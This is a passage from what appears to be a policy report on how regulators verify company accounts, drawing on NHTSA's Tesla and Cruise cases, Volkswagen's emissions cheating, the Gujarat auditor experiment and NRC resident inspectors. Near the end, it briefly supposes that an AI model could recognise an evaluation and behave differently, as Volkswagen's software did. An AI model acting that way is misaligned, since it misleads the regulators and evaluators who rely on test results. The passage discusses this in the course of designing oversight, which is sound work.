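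The figures in NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026), the notice that closed the investigation, point to a different explanation.

| | March 2025 | November 2025 | Sum | NHTSA's closing figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property-damage reports | 93 | 49 | 142 | 142 incidents |
| Distinct vehicles | 47 | 35 | 82 | 82 crashes |

NHTSA's closing figures exactly equal the sums of the two counts, so it evidently added them together. The November run was therefore most likely a supplement with newer incidents rather than a smaller replacement for the first count, though NHTSA's notice does not explain this. The two counts are not evidence that Tesla withdrew or concealed anything.

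The 142 reports may describe fewer than 142 incidents, because NHTSA had told Tesla to count several reports of one incident separately. The figure of 82 crashes could also be wrong if the same car appeared in both runs or crashed more than once. Interpreting such figures requires knowing the period covered and whether a company is counting reports, vehicles or crashes.

NHTSA had received only 17 incident complaints, so most of the evidence came from Tesla's response to the agency's request. NHTSA's crash-reporting order would have been little help, because Tesla classifies Summon as Level 2 and almost all the crashes were too minor to require a report at that level.

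NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2026, after Tesla released six software updates. The agency said that a fraction of one percent of millions of Summon sessions had led to an incident, with no reported injuries. It also said that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect.

### How a company keeps its answers confidential

A company that wants NHTSA to withhold information from the public must follow the procedure in federal regulation 49 CFR Part 512. It sends the agency's Chief Counsel an unredacted copy with the confidential passages in brackets, a redacted copy for the public, a letter justifying the claim, and a certificate. If a whole page is confidential, the company marks the page as such. The investigators still receive the full material.

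Some confidentiality claims cover an entire answer, leaving no public version. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla made such a claim in the poor-visibility investigation.

Once a company claims that material is confidential, NHTSA must keep it confidential until the agency's Chief Counsel rules on the claim. If somebody requests the material under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records, the regulations allow 20 working days for that decision, or 30 in unusual circumstances. One requester argued that a claim expires if NHTSA misses the deadline, but a federal judge rejected this in September 2025, according to the Justice Department's summary of the ruling, *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025). A company can therefore keep a document from the public for as long as NHTSA delays its decision.

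In its request in the audit, Tesla relies on the Act's exemption for confidential commercial information. Tesla argues that competitors could learn how its software works, what data its cars transmit and how it investigates incidents, and that NHTSA has long treated such information as confidential. It adds that some pages contain vehicle identification numbers, which could identify owners, and warns that "nefarious actors" might use the material to smear its brand.

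These reasons are not equally good. A competitor could plausibly save money by copying Tesla's methods of detecting crashes. Vehicle identification numbers are sensitive, but NHTSA can remove them and publish the rest. The fear of a smear is a much weaker reason, because almost any evidence of a safety problem may damage a brand.

Tesla used a similar argument about competition to defend the redactions in its crash reports when *The Washington Post* sued NHTSA for the data on crashes involving driver assistance. The Drive's *Elon Musk's Tesla Cries Competitive Harm Over Self-Driving Crash Data Disclosure* reports that Tesla told the court competitors could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software. Customers and regulators might also want to use the data for this purpose.

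The judge largely sided with Tesla in March 2026. According to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026), the judge held that NHTSA had properly withheld Tesla's crash narratives and the versions of its systems. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) adds that these were both hardware and software versions. The *Post* had pointed out that Tesla drivers can see some of this information on their phones or touchscreens, but the judge replied that a driver's access to individual data points did not make the combined data public.

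On other redactions, the judge found that NHTSA had not shown that releasing Tesla's data on operating conditions would cause foreseeable harm, and had not justified withholding other manufacturers' data. The judge also wanted more information before deciding whether NHTSA could hide the exact locations of crashes to protect privacy.

Two parts of the reasoning make confidentiality claims hard to defeat. A claim depends on how the company making it treats the information, so Tesla can keep its narratives secret even if its competitors publish theirs. And because NHTSA had "routinely" granted Tesla's requests, Tesla had reason to rely on it to do so again, which in effect means that each claim NHTSA grants strengthens the company's next one.

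### What Tesla's robotaxi narratives added

Tesla also withheld from the public the narratives in its robotaxi crash reports, which gave its description of what had happened. The public could still see the fixed fields of each report, and NHTSA staff could read the full narratives throughout.

In May 2026 Tesla reversed its position, and the narratives of 17 robotaxi crashes became public. The March ruling cannot have forced Tesla to do this, because Tesla had won on the issue of narratives.

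In two of the 17 crashes, a human was controlling the car remotely. Because of the order's 30-second window, a crash can count even if a person had taken over from the software before it happened. An outside researcher using the reports to judge Tesla's automated driving might have blamed the software for both crashes without the narratives. The narratives give the researcher reason to also ask how much the remote operator could see, how long commands took to reach the car, and why the automated system needed help.

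NHTSA already had reason to ask such questions. In the Summon investigation, it examined whether a poor connection or a limited camera view kept owners from reacting in time, and found that collisions happened when owners could not see all around the car in the app. A remote robotaxi operator may have better equipment and training, so the Summon crashes do not explain the two robotaxi crashes. But the Summon crashes show why it matters whether the person in control was in the car.

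The release of the narratives let researchers, journalists, local officials and other road users check Tesla's public claims and ask whether NHTSA had responded adequately. It gave NHTSA no new evidence about the crashes, since the agency could always read the narratives.

### Is the confidentiality worth it?

The best argument for confidentiality is that companies write more candidly when only the regulator will read their reports. If lawyers expect journalists to read a narrative, they may cut it down to the fact that two vehicles made contact, which would give NHTSA's staff less information. Tesla's change of policy is a modest test of this argument, which will look stronger if the company's later narratives become noticeably shorter or vaguer.

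Companies also sometimes argue that they will stop sharing information if the government publishes it. That is a serious concern when sharing is voluntary, but Tesla must file crash reports. NHTSA can fine the company for leaving out required facts, though it would struggle to fine a company for writing an uninformative narrative.

Consumer Reports has objected to how much companies can withhold. Outsiders need the system's version to tell whether crashes became more common after an update, and the operating conditions to tell whether a company let its system run where it was not designed to work.

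In its September letter to Tesla, NHTSA wrote that crash reports are critical to "the public's ability to obtain safety-critical information" about partially automated systems. It left that passage out of the October letter, but the point stands, and a report that only NHTSA can read serves just part of its purpose.

The case for secrecy seems strongest for logs, software details and descriptions of how a company detects crashes. Investigators can use these without publishing them, and competitors could learn a lot from them. The case is weaker for a short narrative about a crash on a public road, which other drivers, the police and passers-by may have seen. Tesla also released 17 such narratives, which makes it harder to believe that they would have seriously harmed the company. Permanent secrecy is hard to justify in either case, because details of old software lose their commercial value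 as newer versions replace it.

### The five-second window

Tesla publishes figures on how far its cars travel between crashes with driver assistance on, and attributes a crash to driver assistance if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. NHTSA's order uses 30 seconds, so Tesla and NHTSA can classify the same crash differently.

Suppose a car on driver assistance drifts towards the wrong lane at 65 mph. The driver grabs the wheel, overcorrects and hits a barrier eight seconds later. If the crash is serious enough to report, it counts under NHTSA's order, but Tesla's figures don't count it as a driver-assistance crash. If Tesla also counts it as a manual-driving crash, driver assistance looks safer by comparison both because its own total is lower and because the manual total is higher.

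Tesla presents its five-second window as cautious because it includes crashes that happen after the driver has taken over. The window is long enough to include crashes in which the system switches itself off just before impact. Critics object that it misses crashes in which the system created the danger and the driver spent more than five seconds trying to escape it. At 65 mph, a car covers about 480 feet in five seconds and more than half a mile in 30 seconds.

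A 30-second window has the opposite weakness: it includes crashes that the driver probably caused, such as when he switches the system off, drives normally for 25 seconds and then hits the car in front. NHTSA can accept this because it uses the window to decide which crashes it wants reported, and does not treat every report as evidence that the system was at fault. Tesla uses its window to calculate a safety record, so each crash it includes or leaves out changes the result.

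The disagreement would matter little if hardly any crashes happened between five and 30 seconds after driver assistance switched off. Tesla could publish the number of such crashes, or recalculate its figures with windows of 10, 20 and 30 seconds. NHTSA has asked for much of the necessary data in its investigation of traffic violations. Tesla must supply the miles driven with FSD engaged and show when the system was on during the 30 seconds before each violation. But those timelines cover only incidents relevant to that investigation, so NHTSA would have to ask for more data to recalculate Tesla's overall record.

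## When have the records contradicted the company's account?

Tesla and NHTSA can classify the same crash differently even when both have the facts right. In three other cases, someone obtained evidence that contradicted a company's account of the facts. Cruise left the worst part of a crash out of its briefings and reports. Tesla said it could not find data that its car had sent it. Volkswagen gave regulators false explanations for its cars' emissions.

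### Cruise: the missing 20 feet

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at around 7 mph.

Most of what outsiders know about Cruise's conduct comes from an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. But they worked for Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors, and did not interview any regulators. Where Cruise and regulators remember a meeting differently, the report mostly gives Cruise's account.

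Overnight, Cruise's press office told reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the pedestrian. The staff who wrote this did not yet know it was false. At 3:45 a.m. the company's director of systems integrity worked out from remote-assistance data that the car had moved again, and he told his colleagues. More than 100 employees had heard that the car dragged the pedestrian before Cruise met its regulators that morning. The press office kept repeating the false statement into the afternoon, and Cruise did not remove it from its talking points until 13 October.

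Cruise planned to explain what happened by playing regulators a 45-second video that the car had recorded from nine cameras, which included the dragging, and then answering questions. While preparing for the NHTSA meeting, a deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", but nobody mentioned it in the meeting, where NHTSA's staff thanked Cruise for getting in touch so quickly. The director's internet connection kept failing, and he paused the video at the moment of impact to take questions and never restarted it.

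Cruise's written report that afternoon also left out the dragging, although NHTSA's form asks for a description of what happened after a crash. A paralegal drafted the report and later said he had not known about the dragging. He sent the draft to two lawyers who did know, and nobody suggested adding it. About a week later, Cruise told NHTSA in a second report there were no updates.

Cruise's own video contradicted these reports. NHTSA asked for the file as the meeting ended. Cruise uploaded it at 1:40 p.m. and submitted the first report, which was incomplete, at 2:37 p.m. Ten days later, an NHTSA official told Cruise that the agency had learned of the dragging only by watching the video.

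Officials at California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, maintain that the video Cruise showed them on 3 October ended when the car first stopped. All but one of the Cruise employees who attended said they had shown the full video, although the connection failed at that meeting too. Cruise's security analysts examined the director's computer but could not determine which file he had played.

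A remark from a later meeting gives Cruise some support. On 13 October, Cruise showed the DMV a longer recording whose six camera views omitted the angles that showed the dragging most clearly. According to Cruise's staff, a DMV official objected that this was not the video they had seen and asked for the nine-camera version. That suggests the DMV had seen at least part of the full video on 3 October, but it doesn't show that the connection held until the end.

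San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials watched the same video on the afternoon of 3 October, with no connection problems. They noticed the car move a second time, asked for replays and questioned Cruise about it. Two of the Cruise employees in the room had never seen the video before, and one described seeing the car move again as a "jolt of lightning". The video was clear enough for anyone who could watch all of it, so Cruise could easily have told the other officials in one sentence what they were missing.

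The third regulator, the state's utilities commission, oversees paid robotaxi rides. One of its analysts said in a sworn declaration that a Cruise employee had told her by phone that the car stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance (California Public Utilities Commission, 2023). She also said he had not offered her a video. The employee told Quinn Emanuel that he had offered it and she had declined, and two internal Cruise messages from October support his account. The commission received the video on 19 October, after sending a formal data request. A second analyst declared that Cruise had never volunteered it to her (Dilgassa, 2023).

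The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise then recalled the software in 950 vehicles. In 2024 the company agreed to pay the utilities commission $112,500. Claims Journal (2024) reported that this was the maximum penalty, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise had withheld information.

Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise also agreed to pay $1.5 million and corrected four reports on other, less serious crashes. It had to report to NHTSA every 90 days on its mileage in each zip code, its software updates and its cars' known traffic violations, none of which the normal crash-reporting order requires. NHTSA had caught Cruise in one omission, and it used the settlement to get data it could use to look for others.

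### Did Cruise mean to mislead?

Quinn Emanuel concluded in January 2024 that the evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and a fixation on correcting early news stories that left out the Nissan. Its best argument is that Cruise probably would not have uploaded the full video to NHTSA and played it to city officials if it had been trying to hide the dragging from the DMV that same day.

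Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes an agreement in which prosecutors deferred the case for three years and Cruise paid $500,000. A company may accept such a charge because a trial would cost it more, so the admission does not establish what any particular employee intended, but it is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion.

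The internal records don't settle the question either, because they are much better evidence of what the car did than of what people knew. Employees told the lawyers that a colleague had said Cruise was lucky the DMV hadn't noticed the dragging. That shows relief after the meeting but not a plan made before it. Photographs of a trail of blood at the scene were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m., and more than 100 employees opened the database from 5:11 a.m. onwards. The system logged who opened the database but not whether they looked at the photographs.

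### Benavides v. Tesla: the file on the server

On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver assistance on hit and killed Naibel Benavides in Florida and injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In the lawsuit that followed, Tesla claimed that data about the crash could not be found. The highway patrol's lead investigator had already sought the data from Tesla and testified that he never received it, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial* (2025).

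The car had in fact sent Tesla a "collision snapshot". According to Electrek (2025), the car took about three minutes to bundle its video, event-recorder data and internal network traffic into one file, upload it to Tesla's server and delete its own copy. Electrek is often critical of Tesla, but it based this account on the trial transcript.

The plaintiffs' lawyers took a forensic copy of everything stored on the Autopilot computer to greentheonly, a hacker known for recovering data from damaged Teslas. FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling* (2025) quotes *The Washington Post*'s description of the meeting. Within minutes, he found crash data that the car had marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received that data. Electrek credits the recovery to Alan Moore, an accident-reconstruction expert who testified for the plaintiffs. Probably the hacker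 found the data and Moore examined it for the court.

The deleted data was recoverable because deleting a file usually removes only the link to it. The contents stay on the chip until something overwrites them. If the car had gone back on the road, or someone had wiped the computer for resale, the plaintiffs might have had no way to challenge Tesla's claim.

In June 2025 a federal judge issued a 70-page opinion allowing the case to go to a jury, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The jury found Tesla partly responsible and awarded $243 million against it. Tesla had earlier turned down a $60 million settlement, according to The American Bazaar. After the verdict it asked the court for a new trial or a ruling in its favour, arguing that the driver was solely to blame because he had pressed the accelerator. We can't tell from the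 verdict how much weight the jury gave to the missing data.

Tesla denies hiding anything. In an interview quoted in The Spokesman-Review, its lawyer said the company had been "clumsy" with the data. He told jurors Tesla would never have thought of concealing it, because it helped prove the company's case against the driver. The denial is reasonable, since the recovered file shows that Tesla's server received the snapshot, but not that the people who dealt with the police and the plaintiffs knew it was there. NHTSA's audit of Tesla's late crash reports raises the same problem, that data can reach a server before any employee sees them.

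An honest failure to find data can harm a regulator's investigation as much as concealment, though, because either way the regulator has to work without the best evidence. In this case, the plaintiffs could check Tesla's answer only because they had the hardware.

### Volkswagen: the cars that passed every test

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen certified to US regulators that its diesel cars met the limit for nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. The laboratory tests supported this. When outsiders later measured much higher emissions on the road, the company blamed technical faults and unexpected driving conditions.

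Engineers at West Virginia University took the road measurements for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. They put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them around California in 2013. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. The research group had expected American diesels to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe.

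The engineers published their results in May 2014. California's Air Resources Board and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then asked Volkswagen for an explanation. The company offered several, and in December 2014 it began a recall that it said would solve the problem. If it was right, emissions should have fallen after the repair, but California tested repaired cars in the laboratory and on the road and found only a limited improvement. Volkswagen's other explanations didn't fit the measurements either. The two agencies said they would not approve the 2016 models until the company could explain the results, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software to cheat the tests.

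EPA explains that the software recognised the conditions of an official test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit.

On 18 September 2015, EPA issued Volkswagen a notice of violation covering about 499,000 cars, according to the Congressional Research Service, and a partial settlement of $14.7 billion followed in June 2016. In 2017, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud its customers and the United States, obstructing justice by destroying documents, and importing cars with false statements about their emissions. PBS reported that the company would pay penalties of $2.8 billion in the criminal case and $1.5 billion for civil claims, and would be overseen by an independent monitor.

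Volkswagen's laboratory data were genuine but misleading, because software in the cars detected when they were on a test bench and made them run clean during the test. A regulator who checked every raw reading against the company's summary would have found a perfect match. Only a measurement that the software could not detect as a test could reveal that the readings were misleading.

### Why the cases give no rate

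These three cases don't show how often companies mislead their regulators. We know about them because someone obtained the evidence and it contradicted the company. If a company misreports a crash and nobody asks for the video, the case goes uncounted. Companies whose records match their accounts are also missing, because accurate reports don't lead to consent orders. Three cases, or even thirty, could therefore come from an industry where misleading accounts are common or from one where they are very rare.

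Cruise's consent order comes slightly closer to giving a rate. The company reviewed all its earlier crash reports and found four that needed more detail. But Cruise did the review itself, and the order doesn't give the number of reports reviewed.

To estimate how often independent measurements contradict companies' accounts, someone has to compare the two across a whole group of companies or a random sample of it, including companies nobody suspects. Two studies of air pollution have done this.

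### The Gujarat audit experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with a high potential to pollute must have a private auditor measure their emissions each year and report to the state's pollution regulator. Plants traditionally chose and paid their own auditors, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the client.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement at 473 plants over two years, with the regulator's help. They randomly put about half of the plants under new rules and left the others to hire auditors as before.

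Under the new rules, the experimenters assigned auditors to plants at random instead of letting the plants choose them. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, set high enough to cover proper measurements. Independent engineers then visited a random sample of the plants and repeated the auditors' readings, which the researchers called back-checks. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

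The engineers also took readings at plants under the old rules, so the researchers could measure how inaccurate the ordinary audits were. Auditors there tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. For particulates (fine dust and soot), auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit, when the true figure was 59 percent. Even if every violation they reported was real, they passed almost nine in ten of the plants breaking the law.

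Duflo and colleagues found that auditors working under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully only where the new ones applied. The improvement therefore came at least partly from changing who paid the auditors and whether anyone might check their work, not just from bringing in more honest people.

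The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If emissions followed a bell curve, this would move a plant from the median to about the 42nd percentile. The improvement was modest, but the researchers had changed only the audits, not the limits or the fines.

The experiment's main weakness is that it introduced all the changes together. Comparing the two groups of plants therefore can't help a regulator that can make only one change work out whether random assignment, central payment or back-checks matters most.

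### Chinese power plants and satellites

China gave its coal power plants until July 2014 to meet tighter limits on sulphur dioxide. Instruments in the plants' chimneys measure the gas continuously and send the readings to the authorities, which is close to the data feed some people would like regulators to have for automated vehicles. However, each plant looks after its own instruments, so it has the opportunity to interfere with them as well as a reason to.

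Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared chimney readings from four provinces with satellite measurements of sulphur dioxide in the air above. They looked at how both changed after the July 2014 deadline for meeting the tighter standards. The concentrations that the plants reported fell by 13.9 percent, while the satellite measurements fell by about half as much.

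The plants' reported reduction of 13.9 percent could be accurate even though the satellites recorded a fall of only about 7 percent. Satellites pick up sulphur dioxide from factories, boilers and household stoves as well as power plants. If the plants produced half the gas over an area and cut their output by 13.9 percent, the total would fall by about 7 percent. The plants' instruments also measure the concentration of the gas rather than the total amount, so a plant that burns more coal can emit more sulphur dioxide even while the concentration falls.

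Karplus and colleagues found that satellite measurements matched the plants' readings less well in the three heavily populated regions with a stricter emissions limit. The government set the limit at 50 milligrams per cubic metre in those regions and 200 in the rest of the country, as one of the researchers explains in the MIT Energy Initiative's *Tracking emissions in China*. Plants under the stricter limit had to do the most to comply and had the strongest reason to cheat.

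This is what one would expect if some plants under pressure had doctored their readings, but it could also have an innocent cause, such as other sources of sulphur dioxide changing differently in those regions. The satellites can't separate one chimney's emissions from those of the factory next door, so inspectors can use the study to choose a region but not to prove that a particular plant lied. Its evidence of false reporting is therefore much weaker than the evidence from Gujarat, where engineers went back to the same chimneys.

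### What carries over to other industries

The conflict of interest in Gujarat arises wherever the company under examination chooses and pays the examiner. Cruise chose and paid Quinn Emanuel, and AI developers decide which outside evaluators to admit. The Gujarat figures don't carry over to other industries, so they aren't evidence that 59 percent of carmakers break the rules or that their auditors miss nine violations in ten.

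Random back-checks would also work in crash reporting. NHTSA could pick crash reports at random, demand the video and sensor data for each, and compare them with the company's narrative. It would have to rely on these records because a crash can't be repeated, whereas an engineer can return to a chimney a week later and expect a similar reading.

NHTSA expects about 2,810 five-day reports on automated driving a year, so checking 2 percent of them against video would mean checking 56. That looks manageable, since Tesla once supplied data on 22 named crashes within two weeks. If the agency found serious omissions in six of the 56, it could estimate that about 11 percent of all the reports had serious omissions, with a plausible range of roughly 5 to 21 percent. It currently has no such estimate. Companies would also know that NHTSA might check any of their reports, which could lead them to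 write better narratives even in the reports it never checks. The sample would not reveal crashes that companies had failed to report.

In some ways, checking an AI model is more like measuring a chimney's emissions than investigating a crash, because a regulator with a copy of the model can repeat the developer's test and compare the results. But Volkswagen's software would have passed any number of repeat laboratory tests because it detected when it was being tested, and a model that could recognise an evaluation might do the same. The regulator's test would need to resemble ordinary use so closely that the model could not distinguish them.

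Random assignment is harder to copy in AI testing. Gujarat had many auditors who could all take the same measurements, and a legal limit to compare those measurements with. Few organisations can test the most advanced AI models, they use different methods, and many dangerous capabilities have no agreed limit. Two competent, honest evaluators could disagree about a model, so a regulator could not simply pay them according to how well their results matched.

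Gujarat's plants also had a regulator that could punish them. They presumably cut their emissions because they expected the regulator to act on a truthful report. Where a regulator lacks that power, better audits might make reports more accurate without changing anything else.

The satellite method depends on evidence that the company can't alter. Regulators can often find such evidence after a crash on a public road, but they may not find any for an AI model that a company uses only internally.

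## What do inspectors stationed inside a company find out?

A regulator depends less on outside evidence when its own staff work inside the company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has had resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant since 1981. They read the plant's logs and attend its meetings, so they can learn of a problem before the company writes its account. US bank regulators assign permanent teams to the largest banks for similar reasons. In both industries, inspectors have also failed to recognise serious trouble while working on site.

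### The nuclear resident inspectors

The programme began as a trial in June 1974, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders*. The NRC adopted it in 1977 and posted 20 inspectors the next year. After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, the NRC expanded the programme quickly. In a 2022 backgrounder, the NRC counted about 150 residents, a few of them at fuel factories and construction sites.

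Federal regulation 10 CFR 50.70 gives resident inspectors "immediate unfettered access" to the plant, the same as regular employees have, once they have met the security and radiation rules. The company must provide a rent-free office where nobody can see or overhear the inspector, which helps workers report safety concerns in private. Employees may not warn their colleagues that an inspector has arrived.

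The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026) assigns two resident inspectors to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. A site should not normally go more than three working days in a row without an inspector or a qualified substitute. Inspectors must spend at least 50 hours a year at each site on nights, weekends and holidays, and avoid a predictable pattern. Fifty hours is less than 1 percent of the nights and weekends in a year, so the unpredictable timing probably matters more than the number of hours.

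Resident inspectors start with the control room. Under the NRC's *Plant Status* (2026), they look for unexpected readings and active alarms, and read the operators' logs several times a week to check that the entries match what the panels showed. They attend planning meetings and tour the plant. They may also follow an operator on rounds to find defects and makeshift repairs that nobody has written down.

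The plant's own fault records are one of the inspectors' most useful sources. Every plant runs a corrective action programme, in which staff report defects and managers decide how urgently to fix them. Inspectors can use these reports to find delays like Tarrant's postponed software repair.

The NRC relies on the same system to deal with its own minor findings. Inspectors pass these to the company, and neither they nor their managers track them separately, although inspectors may include some in a twice-yearly review of trends. This lets inspectors concentrate on larger risks, but the NRC's view of small, recurring faults then depends on how well the company keeps its records.

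Residents also check company accounts directly. Plants send performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned power reductions, to the NRC. Submitting them is voluntary, but the figures must be complete and accurate. If a resident knows from the control room that a reactor unexpectedly lost more than 20 percent of its power, she can check whether the company counted the event.

The NRC acknowledges that its inspections cover "only small samples" of what a plant does. Inspectors choose the items that pose the greatest risk instead of picking at random. That is a sensible way to find dangerous faults, but estimating how often a plant's records are wrong overall would take random checks like those in Gujarat.

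Residents and other NRC inspectors may catch problems that the plants' own checks miss. An NRC employee told CNN that they had "found stuff the plants did not find", including significant safety problems. But nobody can compare plants that have residents with plants that don't, because every operating site has them.

### Davis-Besse: the hole in the reactor lid

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a hole in the lid of the reactor's pressure vessel. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the hole measured four inches by five and went six inches down, through the carbon steel to the stainless-steel liner. The liner was less than half an inch thick and was not designed to hold the pressure alone. The NRC had resident inspectors at the plant throughout the years the hole was growing.

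The reactor's cooling water contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Water leaked through a crack in one of the nozzles that pass through the lid, and concentrated acid corroded the steel around the nozzle. Plant staff had seen boric acid on the lid for years. They thought it came from leaking joints higher up, and believed that dry deposits on a hot surface would do little damage.

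FirstEnergy, which ran the plant, also misinformed the NRC. In 2001, after dangerous cracks turned up in another plant's nozzles, the NRC asked operators about their inspections. FirstEnergy overstated how thoroughly it had examined the lid and did not make clear that acid deposits had blocked the view. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor down by the end of the year, but the agency let it run until mid-February. In 2006, FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted that employees had knowingly made false representations to the NRC. It agreed to pay $28 million, and prosecutors deferred the case.

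The false statements help explain why the NRC let the reactor keep running in 2001, but not why its inspectors had missed the problem earlier. The NRC sent a five-person team, including one of the plant's resident inspectors, to the plant. The team found that evidence of the corrosion had existed since at least 1998 and that the company had missed several chances to identify it.

The resident inspectors had some of this evidence too. GAO (2004), Congress's audit office, reproduces a photograph of rust and boric acid on the lid that one resident inspector could see during the plant's 2000 refuelling outage. Residents also knew that boric acid was clogging the plant's air monitors. According to GAO, they did not realise these signs could indicate a serious problem, so they did not fully report them to colleagues who might have recognised the danger. NRC staff told GAO that the agency would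 in any case have acted only on an immediate safety concern.

Meanwhile, the NRC kept rating FirstEnergy as a good performer. This probably made the warnings easier to dismiss, because an inspector is more likely to accept a harmless explanation from a company her own agency trusts.

The NRC's lessons-learned task force concluded that the damage was preventable. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of its work, lists three causes. FirstEnergy had not given safety problems enough attention. The company, the industry and the NRC had all failed to follow up on experience at other plants, where two similar cases had occurred in 1987. The NRC had also failed to put together information it already had or could have obtained.

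The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. Under their current instructions, resident inspectors are to compare trends in cooling-water leaks with radiation, humidity and other readings inside the containment building. At Davis-Besse, each clue had a plausible innocent explanation, and the clues became alarming mainly when considered together.

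More access would not necessarily have prevented this mistake. The inspectors needed to understand what they were seeing, and someone had to clean the lid and examine the metal. The instructions still allow resident inspectors to rely on the company's photographs and video where direct inspection is impossible or unsafe. This may be unavoidable in a highly radioactive area, but photographs can't show the condition of steel covered by acid deposits.

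### Fewer inspections and longer postings

Changes the NRC approved in March 2026, together with others it has made or proposed since 2025, reduce routine inspection hours by 38 percent. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, puts the figure before the cuts at 2,012 hours a year for a typical site with two reactors, so about 1,250 would remain. At least two resident inspectors will stay at each plant and take over some work from visiting specialists.

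King argues that plants have become safer. The yearly number of events that could have led to an accident has fallen by about 60 percent since 2000. Emergency reactor shutdowns since 2020 have averaged roughly half their rate in the programme's first five years, despite a slight recent rise. Inspection findings and indicators above the lowest level of concern have been about 70 percent less common since 2015 than before.

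The figures for accidents and shutdowns are better evidence of safety than the number of findings, since they depend less on inspectors' judgement. King attributes some of the decline in findings to a change in how the NRC assesses security problems, so the decline may not all be due to safer plants. Plants also improved while inspections were frequent, so the trends don't show that plants would have improved as much without frequent inspections. When an inspection finds nothing, the plant may have fixed problems beforehand because it expected inspectors.

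The NRC is also raising the threshold at which inspectors must document a finding. Plants must still correct the faults, but outsiders will see fewer problems of very low significance in inspection reports. At least one staff member formally objected to the new threshold, in a document that the NRC has not made public.

The Davis-Besse case is a reason to look closely at how the NRC is changing its reviews of plants' fault records. *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, a set of slides by Obadina and Siwy, suggests that one option was to send a team only in response to a problem. The commissioners chose to keep a regular inspection, but only every three years, with two inspectors instead of four and a narrower scope (Herrera 2026, *Staff Requirements*). The NRC is to assess the combined effect of its changes and may increase inspections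 again if safety declines significantly.

In September 2025 the commissioners also raised the limit on a resident inspector's posting from seven years to ten because the NRC was struggling to fill the jobs (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). Hanson (2025), in *Commissioner Hanson’s Comments on SECY-25-0042*, supported the change because residents must live near the plant, and the old limit forced them to move at least every seven years.

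Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025*, reports that seven resident offices fell below 90 percent staffing that year, although this was an improvement. An inspector in her ninth year at a plant is probably better than an empty post, but after ten years she may have worked with some of the plant's managers for longer than with anyone at the NRC.

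A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, *H.R. 4809* (2025), would extend the programme by assigning resident inspectors to closed nuclear plants until their spent fuel is in dry storage.

### How bank supervisors work

Banks are harder to inspect by walking around because bad loans aren't visible, so supervisors rely mainly on documents, data and questions. In 2014, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. The teams receive daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports from the bank, meet its managers regularly, and examine particular risks in more detail.

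Eisenbach, Haughwout and other economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York describe this work in *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (2017). A supervisor might ask a manager, "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" The answer may show that nobody seriously considered the alternative, which is unlikely to appear in a standard report.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has placed resident examiners in the largest ones. UK supervisors mostly work from their own offices and visit banks when they need to. They can also require a bank to pay for a report by an outside expert, under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. Letting the bank choose the expert creates some of the conflict of interest found in Gujarat, but the regulator must approve the choice and can instead appoint the expert itself.

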